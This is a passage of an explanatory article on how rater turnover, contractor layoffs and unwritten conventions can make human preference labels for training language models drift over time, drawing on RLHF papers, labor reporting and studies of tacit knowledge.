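# Rater turnover and drift in the unwritten standards behind AI preference labels

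## What is a preference label, and what does it mean for its standard to drift?

A preference label is a rater's record of which of two AI answers to the same prompt is better. Raters are people paid to judge model answers, usually through a contractor. Companies that build language models collect these labels in bulk and train their models on them, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 raters through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. More recently, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as reproduced on the site ConductAtlas, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of workers it engages through data work platforms.

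Labs ask raters to compare answers because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer and because, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The label is only relative, since the rater picks one answer even when both are right or both are wrong.

Every pick depends on a labeling standard, which is everything that determines how a case is labeled. Part of the standard is written in guidelines, and the rest is in the minds of the raters, who join and leave over time.

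### From one prompt to a trained model

Suppose a user pastes in a cover letter and asks whether it is ready to send. The letter names the wrong company in its second paragraph and otherwise repeats the résumé. The model writes two answers. The blunt one reads in full, "No, you have the wrong company in paragraph two, and the rest repeats your résumé. Fix both." The softer one runs to 250 words, opens with praise for the letter's tone, mentions the same two faults halfway through and ends with encouragement. Both are correct. A rater picks the blunt answer, and the lab stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but usually doesn't record the rater's reason.

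OpenAI's raters each ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, which was faster than comparing one pair at a time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The training set covered about 33,000 prompts.

From these pairs the lab trains a reward model, a second model whose only job is to give any answer a score. The usual recipe is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for analyzing paired comparisons:

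$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r(x,A)$ is the score of answer A, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. With equal scores the chance is 50%. A lead of one point raises it to 73%, two points to 88%, and three points to 95%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the formula's underlying assumption that each answer has a hidden strength and people's choices are a noisy reflection of it.

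Nobody knows the scores at the outset. Training finds them by making the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the pairs. The effect, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains it, is that the model's win probabilities move toward the win rates in the data. If 70% of raters choose the blunt answer, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85 points in its favor. If only 40% choose it, the gap is about −0.41 and the softer answer now scores higher. (A real reward model does not fit each pair separately. It picks up a general taste for bluntness or softness from thousands of pairs like this one.)

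The formula does not refer to the guidelines or to who the raters were. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooling comparisons from many people produces a score that depends on whom the lab sampled and how it combined their choices, not a neutral "human preference". Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, writes that this one score also compresses many qualities, including helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length.

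In the last step, the lab trains the main model against the reward model. The main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. OpenAI used about 31,000 further prompts for this step without human labels, so the scores depended only on what the reward model had already learned. A training run is one such round, ending in a new version of the model, and labs repeat the process. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 successive versions of Meta's social chat models, with raters' choices as the main reward signal throughout. Some labs now get part of their labels from an AI judge, a language model that compares answers in place of a rater, though Lambert notes that the exact mix behind the latest models is unknown.

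### What guidelines settle and what convention settles

If the softer answer instead wrongly told the user that the letter was ready to send, the written guidelines would decide the case. The instructions that Ouyang and colleagues gave raters for their final evaluations rank truth and harmlessness above helpfulness in most tasks. Outside high-stakes fields such as medicine or law, they make an exception for an answer that is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful. An answer that wrongly approves the letter is far from meeting that exception, so any careful rater would pick the blunt one.

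Both answers in the original pair are true. Under the same instructions, raters were to mark down "overly long or rambling answers" and favor kindness and consideration. That leaves open whether 250 words is overly long for this question and whether a bare "no" is unkind. For borderline cases, raters were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, and after that to use their own "best judgment".

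A rater who sees fifty such pairs a week is unlikely to decide each one from scratch. Raters form habits and compare notes, which can lead to a convention, a shared, unwritten way of settling cases that the guidelines leave open, such as "if the facts are the same, take the shorter one". A convention might also start with an answer to one rater's question. OpenAI's researchers answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, where an answer can guide everyone who reads it even if nobody adds it to the written instructions.

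In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge which answer each of 21 written principles favored for every pair in two public safety datasets. In 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favored different answers, and in others no principle favored either answer. Even where the principles agreed, the human label contradicted them 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% in the other. The raters had never worked from those 21 principles, and a model interpreted them, so the figures are better read as a rough measure of how much room for judgment raters had than as a count of broken rules.

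Raters commonly disagree about length and tone, so the cover letter is a typical hard case. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several raters judged every pair of answers, and found real disagreement about the winner in 39% of pairs in the first and 24% in the second. In a sample of these disagreements, the most common cause was how long and detailed an answer should be, which played a part in 38% of cases in the first dataset and 44% in the second. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% and 24%.

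### Four ways for the labels to change

Suppose 70% of labels on pairs like the cover letter example favor the blunt answer in March, and 40% do in September. Drift is one of four possible explanations for the change.

A change in preference labels could be chance, since raters lose concentration, misread and click the wrong button. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls such unwanted variation noise and separates it from disagreement that comes from raters' beliefs and experience. Noise has no consistent direction, so it averages out as labels accumulate. A fall from seven raters in ten to four in ten could easily be luck, but a fall from 700 in 1,000 to 400 could not. Noise is common. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues had three raters judge each pair. On a test set with one randomly chosen label per pair, training barely moved a reward model's accuracy,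 from 59.0% to at most 60.2%. On pairs where all three raters agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to about 71%. The single labels were too noisy to show the improvement. Unclear guidelines are usually listed as a source of noise, but besides causing random errors, they can lead raters to adopt a convention, whose effect does not average out as labels accumulate.

Label drift is an unintended change over time in how the same items would be labeled. Given the same guidelines, letter, and two answers, the September raters would choose differently from the March raters. Individual raters can change their habits; Lambert remarks that preferences "drift during and after labeling". But labels can also drift because raters are replaced, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose ten of 20 raters leave between March and September and ten new people replace them. The ten who are present in both periods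 are stayers, those present only in March are leavers, and those present only in September are newcomers. If the stayers still choose the blunt answer 70% of the time and the newcomers choose it 30% of the time, the overall rate falls to 50% when everyone does equal work. If the newcomers produce 80% of the labels, it falls to 38%. Turnover, the replacement of raters between two periods, therefore needs to be measured both by the share of raters replaced (here half) and by the share of labels the newcomers produce (here up to four-fifths).

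A guideline revision is a deliberate change to the written standard. For example, after version 12 of their model used far too many emoji and engagement fell, Nie and colleagues adjusted both the guidelines and the mix of data for the next three versions. Ouyang and colleagues write that their instructions at OpenAI "evolved over the course of the project". They also told raters to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, and truth and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so one rater could correctly give the same pair opposite labels for the two purposes.

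A revision should leave a dated document. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 edition) is a public example of a versioned written standard. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it the company's "formal framework for model behavior." The *Model Spec* covers how models should behave, not how raters should label, and its public text may omit details. According to Lambert, labs rarely release the instructions that raters work from, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell a revision from drift.

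The remaining possibility is that the standard stayed the same and the answers changed. By September the model has improved. Its soft answers are tighter and its blunt ones perhaps a little curt, so raters with the same standard as in March now pick the soft ones more often. Meta saw a version of this in its own labeling. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that as the model improved, the share of pairs that raters marked "negligibly better" or unsure rose sharply, because two good answers are hard to tell apart.

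This last change comes with every new training run because a reward model is reliable only on answers that resemble those it learned from. As training changes the answers the main model writes, the old reward model begins to misjudge them. Meta therefore gathered new labels on answers from the latest version of Llama 2 before each round of tuning. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six such rounds for Llama 3. The prompts got harder as the model improved, and the reward model was trained on each round's labels together with all the earlier ones.

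*CharacterFlywheel* reports that a reward model trained on labels up to September 2024 picked the human choice 72.5% of the time on that month's batch of fixed conversations, but only 56–58% on the three later batches, where guessing would give 50%. Nie and colleagues had kept their guidelines nearly constant and attribute the drop to a shift in the data. They also found that a model retrained on everything up to December did slightly better on the September batch than the original had, which they take as a sign that the labels stayed compatible. This is some evidence against a complete reversal of the standard, which would probably have hurt accuracy on the old batch. But a modest drift might not have lowered it, because every batch contained different answers and a model can learn one preference for the older style and another for the newer.

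### Cohorts, anchor items and agreement

Anchor items avoid this problem by keeping the answers fixed. An anchor item is a comparison that raters receive again in later batches. An example is the cover letter with its two original answers, included in the March, June and September batches. A cohort is the group of raters who produced the labels for a given period or batch. The 40 people who labeled in March form one cohort and the 40 who labeled in September form another, even if 25 people are in both. If 28 of the March cohort and 16 of the September cohort choose the blunt answer under identical guidelines, improved answers cannot explain the difference and chance is unlikely to, so the standard has probably moved.

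Labs more often report within-batch agreement, which is how often raters in the same batch give the same label to the same item. If seven of ten raters choose the blunt answer and three choose the soft one, 24 of the 45 possible pairs of raters agree, or 53%. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% for the raters who produced their training data and 77.3% for a second group who had not. Within-batch agreement is a useful check on noise, but it cannot detect drift. If a later batch splits three to seven, agreement is still 53%. Agreement would also stay at 100% if a unanimous batch were replaced by one that unanimously chose the opposite answer.

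In a more relevant test from the same paper, Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out, against 72.4% on the groups that had supplied the training labels. So different people can apply nearly the same standard, at least when they have passed the same screening and work on the same project. A rater who joins six months later is in a different position, because they have missed any decisions made in the chat room in the meantime.

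It is not obvious whether replacing raters changes the standard, or whether such a change matters. Newcomers may learn the convention from the remaining raters within a week, in which case heavy turnover would do little harm. A stable team may also drift together with no turnover at all. If the standard does change, the effect may be limited to pairs like the cover letter, where either answer would have served the user, or it may alter the tone of everything the next model writes.

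## How often are contract raters replaced, and why?

No AI lab or labeling company appears to have published an attrition rate for the people who produce its preference labels. The evidence consists of a few tenure figures, mostly for related kinds of data work, and news reports of layoffs, canceled projects and closures in 2025 and 2026. The tenure figures suggest that a pool of raters loses between a third and a half of its members in an ordinary year. The news reports show that a single decision by a client can also put a thousand or more raters out of work at once.

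### How long raters stay

The most relevant figure is a median tenure of one year at the current employer, among 160 US data workers surveyed between April and July 2025. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, also reports that 21% had stayed more than three years. Respondents worked for 28 vendors in jobs ranging from rating search results to training chatbots. The sample was not random, since the union campaigns over these jobs and recruited respondents through social media and worker networks. This probably biases complaints about pay more than start dates, but the networks may miss people who have just started, in which case the true median is below a year.

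Time in a job so far is not the same as time until leaving. But if the pool keeps a constant size and everyone is equally likely to leave in any given month, the two have the same distribution, and a median of one year means that half the pool leaves each year. In that case only 12.5% of workers would have passed three years. The reported 21% points to a mixed workforce, with a long-serving core and a larger group that comes and goes quickly. (Fast hiring would also pull the median down without anyone leaving.)

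Two older figures are similar. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, put average tenure at 25 months for entry-level staff at the Nairobi center of Sama, a company that tagged images and classified data for clients such as Google. If staff leave at a constant rate, about 38% leave each year. For Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) cites a 2018 estimate by Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis that half the workers left within 12 to 18 months, or 37–50% a year. It also cites an estimate by Stewart and colleagues that about 26% of the pool retires and is replaced, but it doesn't give the period, so the figure can't be converted to an annual rate.

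Raters apply a single labeling standard for less time than they stay with a vendor, because vendors move them between projects. Varsha Bansal interviewed ten raters at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, for The Guardian in September 2025; the sociologist Antonio Casilli reprints the article in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). One of the ten had worked on five projects since the spring of 2024. Another GlobalLogic worker told the union's researchers that her tasks changed without warning after she had become skilled at judging factual accuracy and tone. Her project lost an experienced rater even though she stayed with her employer.

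### Why they leave

Most of the documented departures happened in groups, when a client cut back or ended a project. Workers told Bansal that GlobalLogic began rating work for Google in 2023 with 25 "super raters", its better-paid specialists, and expanded that team to almost 2,000. Rolling layoffs began in early 2025, and by September roughly 1,500 raters remained, including generalists. Because the peak figure excludes generalists, the total number of raters probably fell by more than 500.

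WIRED reported that more than 200 raters on Google's AI products lost their jobs in August 2025, and that GlobalLogic was the worst affected contractor (summarized in Goreja, 2025, *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off*). One of the raters, Andrew Lauzon, asked why and was told only that there was a "ramp-down on the project". Google says these ratings help it measure its systems and "do not directly impact" its models. If that is right, turnover at GlobalLogic would affect Google's evaluations more than its training data.

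Musen, a larger project that the recruiting startup Mercor ran for Meta, employed some 5,000 people at its peak, according to Business Insider. On November 11, 2025, Mercor told the contractors that the project was over because of "project scope changes" (Ngo, 2025, *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*). A contractor quoted in *AI Companies Are Treating Their Workers Like Human Garbage* (Wilkins) had heard repeatedly that the client was happy and had extended the work to the end of the year. Mercor then invited the same people to join a very similar project, Nova, for $16 an hour instead of $21. One person who accepted described the work as functionally the same.

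On April 16, 2026, Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 staff in Nairobi after failing to persuade Meta to keep a contract. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that most of them worked on the Meta program.

A lab can also lose its raters when it changes vendors or a vendor leaves the business. In *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, Vota (2026) recounts that Sama dropped its work for OpenAI in early 2022. Most of the roughly three dozen people on that work moved to lower-paid projects inside Sama. A tenure survey would have counted them as staying, even though OpenAI lost the whole team. Sama itself began to liquidate in November 2026, citing lawsuits, according to a letter to creditors that TIME's Perrigo (2026) saw and reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*.

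Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026. At its peak, the marketplace reportedly connected more than 500,000 workers to tasks, according to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk*. On the same day, Amazon withdrew those workers from SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, two of its services for data labeling and human review, so teams using them there also had to find new people. Amazon's notice, quoted in The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, gives only "an assessment" as the reason. Krista Pawloski, who started on the platform in 2008, writes in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race* that Amazon had for years let rivals such as Outlier, Mercor and Prolific take its market share. Some workers had already followed the work to those platforms, where a lab might hire them again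 through a different vendor.

Labs can also bring the work in-house. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026), drawing on WIRED, describes anger in a 6,500-person unit where Meta had drafted engineers to label data. If those engineers compare answers, they may well judge a curt technical reply differently from the teachers and writers who made up much of GlobalLogic's early intake.

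Resignations over pay and conditions get less news coverage than layoffs. In the union's survey, the median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% got paid for waiting. WIRED reported that GlobalLogic's super raters earned $28–32 an hour if hired directly and $18–22 for the same work if hired through subcontractors. These are good reasons to take another job, but there is no published count of raters who did. Many survey respondents valued the remote work and flexible hours and wanted to stay if pay improved. Sama paid its Nairobi staff about 2.5 times the Kenyan minimum wage, which may help explain the 25-month average there, though one company in a different labor market is weak evidence.

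Some raters say that their employers dismissed them for complaining. A complaint reported by Fortune (2025) alleges that GlobalLogic fired Ricardo Levario, a task lead, for raising pay issues, and workers laid off that August made similar allegations about their dismissals. Suspensions remove raters temporarily, and 31% of respondents to the union's survey had experienced one, usually without pay. A former worker at Outlier, another labeling platform, was suspended for three months before a manager restored the account. A rater who returns after such a suspension counts as retained, despite having missed three months of decisions about hard cases.

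Automation is the cause with the weakest evidence. WIRED cited internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was training an AI system that could take over the rating, and 36% of the survey's respondents believed they were training their own replacement. Neither establishes that automation had caused a layoff. Demand for people was still strong in August 2026, when Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to Lora Kelley's New York Times article, republished in The Star as *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Raters can also stay in the job but have a model do the judging. The Next Web cites a 2023 study in which up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers were using AI for their tasks.

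Turnover often coincides with other changes, which makes its effect hard to isolate. In April 2025, during its layoffs, GlobalLogic gave raters new guidelines under which a model could repeat a user's slur without committing a safety violation, as long as the model had not introduced the slur. Google denies that its hate speech policies changed. Labels from 2024 and late 2025 could differ because of the new guidelines, the change in the workforce, or both.

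### Turnover by heads and by labels

For a dataset, it matters less how many raters left than how much of the labeling they did. Suppose 100 raters work on a project and 20 of them make 80% of the labels. Each of those 20 makes 4%, and each of the other 80 makes 0.25%. By September the project has lost ten of the busy raters and ten of the rest. Turnover is 20% by heads, but by labels it is

$$10 \times 4\% + 10 \times 0.25\% = 42.5\%$$

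If all 20 leavers had been occasional raters, the label figure would have been 5%. If they had been the 20 busy ones, it would have been 80%. In general, with $n_i$ for the number of labels that rater $i$ made in the first period, $R$ for everyone who worked in that period and $L$ for the leavers among them:

$$T_{\text{heads}} = \frac{|L|}{|R|} \qquad\qquad T_{\text{labels}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in L} n_i}{\sum_{i \in R} n_i}$$

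Real marketplaces can be more lopsided than this example. *Understanding Workers, Developing Effective Tasks, and Enhancing Marketplace Dynamics* (2017) analyzed one where 52.7% of workers were active on only one day and together completed 2.4% of the tasks. If they all left, turnover would be more than 50% when measured by number of workers but only 2.4% when weighted by tasks completed.

The leavers' share of the old labels measures how much experience has gone, but it doesn't determine who makes the new labels. In the example, suppose the ten remaining busy raters double their output and ten newcomers take over the occasional work. The newcomers then make only 2.5% of the September labels, even though the people who left had made 42.5% of the March labels. Conversely, if all of GlobalLogic's 25 original super raters had stayed while the team grew to almost 2,000, turnover by either formula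 would have been zero, but the originals would have been little more than 1% of the team.

All of these figures require every label to have a date and a pseudonym for the rater. The pseudonym has to stay the same across projects and vendors, or a Musen contractor who accepted the Nova offer will look like a new rater.

Replacement compounds. If a project replaces a random set of raters responsible for 30% of its labels each quarter, the original raters' share of labels after $k$ quarters is $0.7^k$. Their share falls to 70%, 49%, 34% and, after a year, 24%. The 30% rate is higher than the tenure figures imply, since a pool that loses half its members in a year loses about 16% a quarter.

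Departures are unlikely to be random, however. If turnover is confined to the same 30% of positions, the original raters still make 70% of the labels at the end of the year. The survey's surplus of people with over three years' service suggests that many pools fall between this case and random replacement. And since labs such as Meta train reward models on old and new labels together, the original raters' share of all the data is larger than their share of the latest batch. If 30% of raters were replaced at random each quarter, and the data consisted of an initial batch and four quarterly batches of equal size, the original raters would have made 55% of all the labels.

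### Gradual replacement and the loss of a whole pool

A project that replaces the raters who make 30% of its labels every quarter can have similar annual turnover to one that keeps everybody for a year and then loses them all, but only the first gives newcomers experienced colleagues to learn from. Each new group joins raters who still make 70% of the labels. Newcomers can ask them about hard cases, or hear them argue in meetings like those GlobalLogic held to settle disagreements. After three more quarters few of the original raters are left, but each new group has worked alongside raters from earlier ones.

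The Sama layoffs offered no such overlap to any team that took over the work. Atkin and colleagues found favorable results for people who had left Sama, but Vota points out that those workers left one at a time, while the company was hiring for a large contract. Nobody has measured what happens when 1,108 people with the same skills leave together. A lab that loses a pool this way keeps the written guidelines and the stored labels, but it has no remaining raters whose current judgments it could compare with the newcomers'. When the vendor also liquidates, the team leads who answered raters' questions are likely to scatter too.

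Musen was an intermediate case. The project ended for everyone on the same day, but the invitation to Nova could have brought thousands of its raters back to nearly identical work at 24% less pay. How much of the old team's practice carried over depended on how many raters accepted, and on whether the most experienced, who may have had the best alternatives, refused.

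## What do experienced raters know that the guidelines leave out?

Mercor invited its Musen raters to join Nova. It could have given the same instructions to 5,000 strangers, but they would not have known how long an answer could be before the Musen team called it padded, or which small errors that team usually forgave. Somebody could probably have written some of that down. Some of it is easier to show than to describe, and the team may never have agreed on some cases.

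### Why guidelines run out

Guidelines list several qualities to look for in an answer, and in a hard pair neither answer is better on all of them. In the cover letter example, the blunt answer is shorter but the softer one is kinder. A lab can rank the two qualities, but a rule that always puts brevity first leads to the wrong choice when a user writes about a death in the family. The rule then needs an exception, and somebody has to decide when it applies. OpenAI's exception for much more helpful answers left each rater to judge how much more helpful an answer had to be.

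Raters also have to interpret the words in the guidelines. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Given a soft answer and a blunt one, a rater who wants support for the user would pick the soft one and a rater who wants action would pick the blunt one, and both would be following an instruction to prefer the more helpful answer. Each would probably make the same choice a month later, so showing them the pair again would not reveal that they interpret the word differently.

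Longer definitions leave out less, but they still don't cover everything. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) says that guidelines can only approximate a clear judgment on every possible item, and that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave some room for interpretation. Facebook's moderator guidelines, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages.

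Guidelines also go out of date as models change. A document from March may not mention answers that end with a question to the user, because the March model never wrote any. New rules can also leave questions unanswered. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, the reprint of Bansal's article on GlobalLogic, cites a report that in December 2024 Google told contractors working on Gemini to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise. They were to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. A rater with no medical training would then have to rate answers about chemotherapy, but the instruction doesn't cover how to choose between two answers when they understand only half of each.

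### Tacit knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." He called this kind of knowledge tacit. People recognize a face or drive a car without being able to state the rules they follow. A rater who spots padding at a glance may also be unable to explain how.

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied how such knowledge moves between groups. In early 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced the TEA laser, a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. By the summer of 1971, Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. But nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports. The successful groups had visited, telephoned, or exchanged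 staff with a laboratory that had the skill.

One missing detail was the length of the lead from a large capacitor to the top electrode. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains that the lead had to be short, or its inductance would stop the laser from working. People who had only a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long. Visitors to a working laboratory saw a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode and built one too, even if they didn't know why it mattered.

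Written instructions sometimes misled people. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of a laser's electrodes, which gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A second laboratory found the machining impossible. A third filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American one used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked.

Competing laboratories withheld some of the missing knowledge, so not all of it was tacit in Polanyi's sense. One scientist told Collins that he gave visitors "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) later distinguished five kinds of knowledge that pass through personal contact. Its new case was the measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal. For about 20 years, a Moscow group had reported that the vibrations died away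 very slowly, but Western laboratories could not match this result until 1999, after a Moscow scientist had twice worked in Glasgow for a week. The table applies the five kinds to raters, with invented examples.

| Kind of knowledge | Example from Collins | What it might be for a rater | Could someone write it down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | Tricks of the trade that a laboratory keeps to itself | A shortcut that a fast rater doesn't share | Yes, if the rater has a reason to share it |
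| Mismatched salience (the expert doesn't realize what the learner needs to hear) | Hanging the crystal from a very short thread | Checking first whether the opening sentence answers the question | Yes, once a newcomer's mistakes expose the gap |
| Ostensive (easier to show than to describe) | How much grease to put on the thread | How curt is too curt | Not in words alone, but labeled examples can show it |
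| Unrecognized | The varnish that Stradivarius's apprentices learned to use | Forgiving repetition when the user seems anxious | Only after someone notices the habit |
| Uncognizable (a skill nobody can spell out) | Forming acceptable sentences in one's own language | Hearing that "Fix both" sounds brusque | No, but fluent speakers mostly have it already |

The last row is probably the least worrying if newcomers resemble the people they replace. Collins thought no knowledge of that kind had passed between the Moscow and Glasgow groups, because they already shared the broad language of science. This kind of knowledge could matter more when a lab moves its labeling to another country, where the same sentence may sound ruder or friendlier.

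Raters' tacit knowledge is probably easier to pass on than laser builders' was, because raters work with text. A lab can put an actual pair of answers into the guidelines, mark the right choice, and so show newcomers a standard it can't define. A photograph of a greased thread is much less useful. But raters have a serious disadvantage, which is that the loss of their knowledge is harder to notice. A laser without the right wiring doesn't fire, so its builder knows that something is missing, whereas a label from a newcomer who has missed a convention looks like any other.

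Some of what experienced raters know may belong to the group rather than to any one rater. Taber's review of Collins's 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* describes Collins's argument that an important form of tacit knowledge is located in society and individuals draw on it. A rater convention is a small example. Choosing the shorter answer is the right way to settle a tie on one project because the other raters there do the same, but it is only a personal habit on a project where they don't.

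### How criteria change during grading

Raters also learn their criteria from the answers they grade. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) is a small study from the GPT-3.5 era in which nine software practitioners wrote automatic checks for a model's output. The model had to extract up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. The practitioners had up to 40 minutes and graded some of the outputs themselves as they worked.

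Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after they saw kinds of bad output they had not expected, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them at first failed any output that contained anything other than proper nouns, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to pass those in which most of the entries were proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues called such changes "criteria drift".

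Participants in the study also interpreted the same written rule in different ways. They all had a criterion against hashtags in the output, but one thought the model should ignore the name Nike if the tweet contained "#Nike", while another wanted it to extract Nike without the symbol. One of them realized what they meant by the rule only after grading several outputs.

Only some of this counts as label drift. A rater who relaxes "all" to "most" has drifted, because an output that failed an hour ago would now pass. Making up a rule about tables on first seeing one is different, because it doesn't change how the rater would judge an old pair without a table. One participant in the study held to an earlier standard instead, twice giving a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. A convention could start in the same way, when a rater follows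 a precedent after forgetting or rejecting the reason for it.

Contract raters apply someone else's standard, so they have less freedom to revise it than people who write their own. They also work for months, while participants in the study by Shankar and colleagues worked for 40 minutes. Shankar and colleagues doubted that more time would have settled the participants' criteria, because these depended on the outputs under review. If they are right, each new version of a model gives raters new reasons to revise their criteria.

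Later work supports part of this picture. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined and added criteria after seeing outputs, but raises the possibility that they were responding to those particular outputs rather than changing their standards. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers score the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. Individual scores were only moderately consistent, with a correlation of 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But neither the average score nor the weight people gave to criteria such as originality and clarity shifted significantly, which suggests that a group's standard can stay stable even when individual scores vary. Group standards can also change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found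 that voters on the public site Chatbot Arena grew harsher toward unchanged models, though their choices between those models held fairly steady.

### From private habits to conventions

A private habit becomes a convention when other raters adopt it, and the buyer of the labels has the first chance to influence which habits spread. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a typical contract in which the vendor delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer and the vendor agree on detailed instructions with corner cases, use the first weeks for calibration, and expect to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones. Raters can infer what the buyer wants from the work that gets rejected. If a reviewer returns three soft answers in a row, a rater may conclude that the project prefers blunt ones, even if the reviewer was objecting to a factual error in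 each.

Chat channels, like the one OpenAI ran for its raters, spread decisions faster. But a rater who joins a month later has to know that a question came up before they can search for the answer.

Meetings are a third route, and the best public account of them comes from a rater who had worked at GlobalLogic since spring 2024. She told Bansal that other raters received the same cases to check that their ratings agreed. If they did not, the raters held a consensus meeting. In practice, she said, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". The sociologist Antonio Casilli told Bansal that people with stronger cultural capital or greater motivation may sway a group's decision.

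This is one worker's description of one contractor, and other meetings may well have gone better. Researchers told Bansal that such collaboration can improve accuracy, and two people who compare their reasons can catch a mistake that either would have missed alone. But within-batch agreement calculated after the meeting will be high whether the raters found a better reading or one of them gave in. If a forceful rater wins most of the arguments, the convention may be little more than that person's taste. It could end when they leave, or last for years because everyone else has got used to it.

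Raters at GlobalLogic had little time for careful discussion. One rater's time limit for reading, checking and rating answers of about 500 words fell from 30 minutes to 15 per task. Another had less than a week of training, and a supervisor later told her to "just get the numbers done". The rater who described the meetings also said the guidelines changed too fast for raters to apply them consistently. Raters in that position need quick rules, and the quickest ones rely on whatever is easy to see.

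Raters can develop some of the same shortcuts without any contact with each other. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators collapsed several criteria into a few intuitive judgments over three rounds of grading. They tended to treat dense answers with many references as better, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. Newcomers are likely to arrive with the same shortcut, so it could persist even if a lab replaced its whole team. Local decisions are more easily lost, such as a ruling at a May meeting that a one-line answer is acceptable for a yes-or-no question. Newcomers wouldn't guess that ruling, but they could learn it by training beside veterans.

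### One standard or many opinions

Different labels from new raters are a problem in some tasks but not in others. Röttger and colleagues distinguish prescriptive from descriptive labeling tasks. In a prescriptive task, raters apply one standard, such as a company's content policy, and keep their own views out of it, so disagreement means that someone has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. A descriptive task asks for raters' own views, much as a survey does, so disagreement may be exactly what the researcher wants to record.

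Röttger and colleagues had 60 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, with 20 people randomly assigned to each of three groups. The first group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to answer whether it met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered that same question with only a short definition.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
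|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is a measure of agreement that makes allowance for chance. If $P$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement that raters would reach by picking labels at random, in the same overall proportions, then

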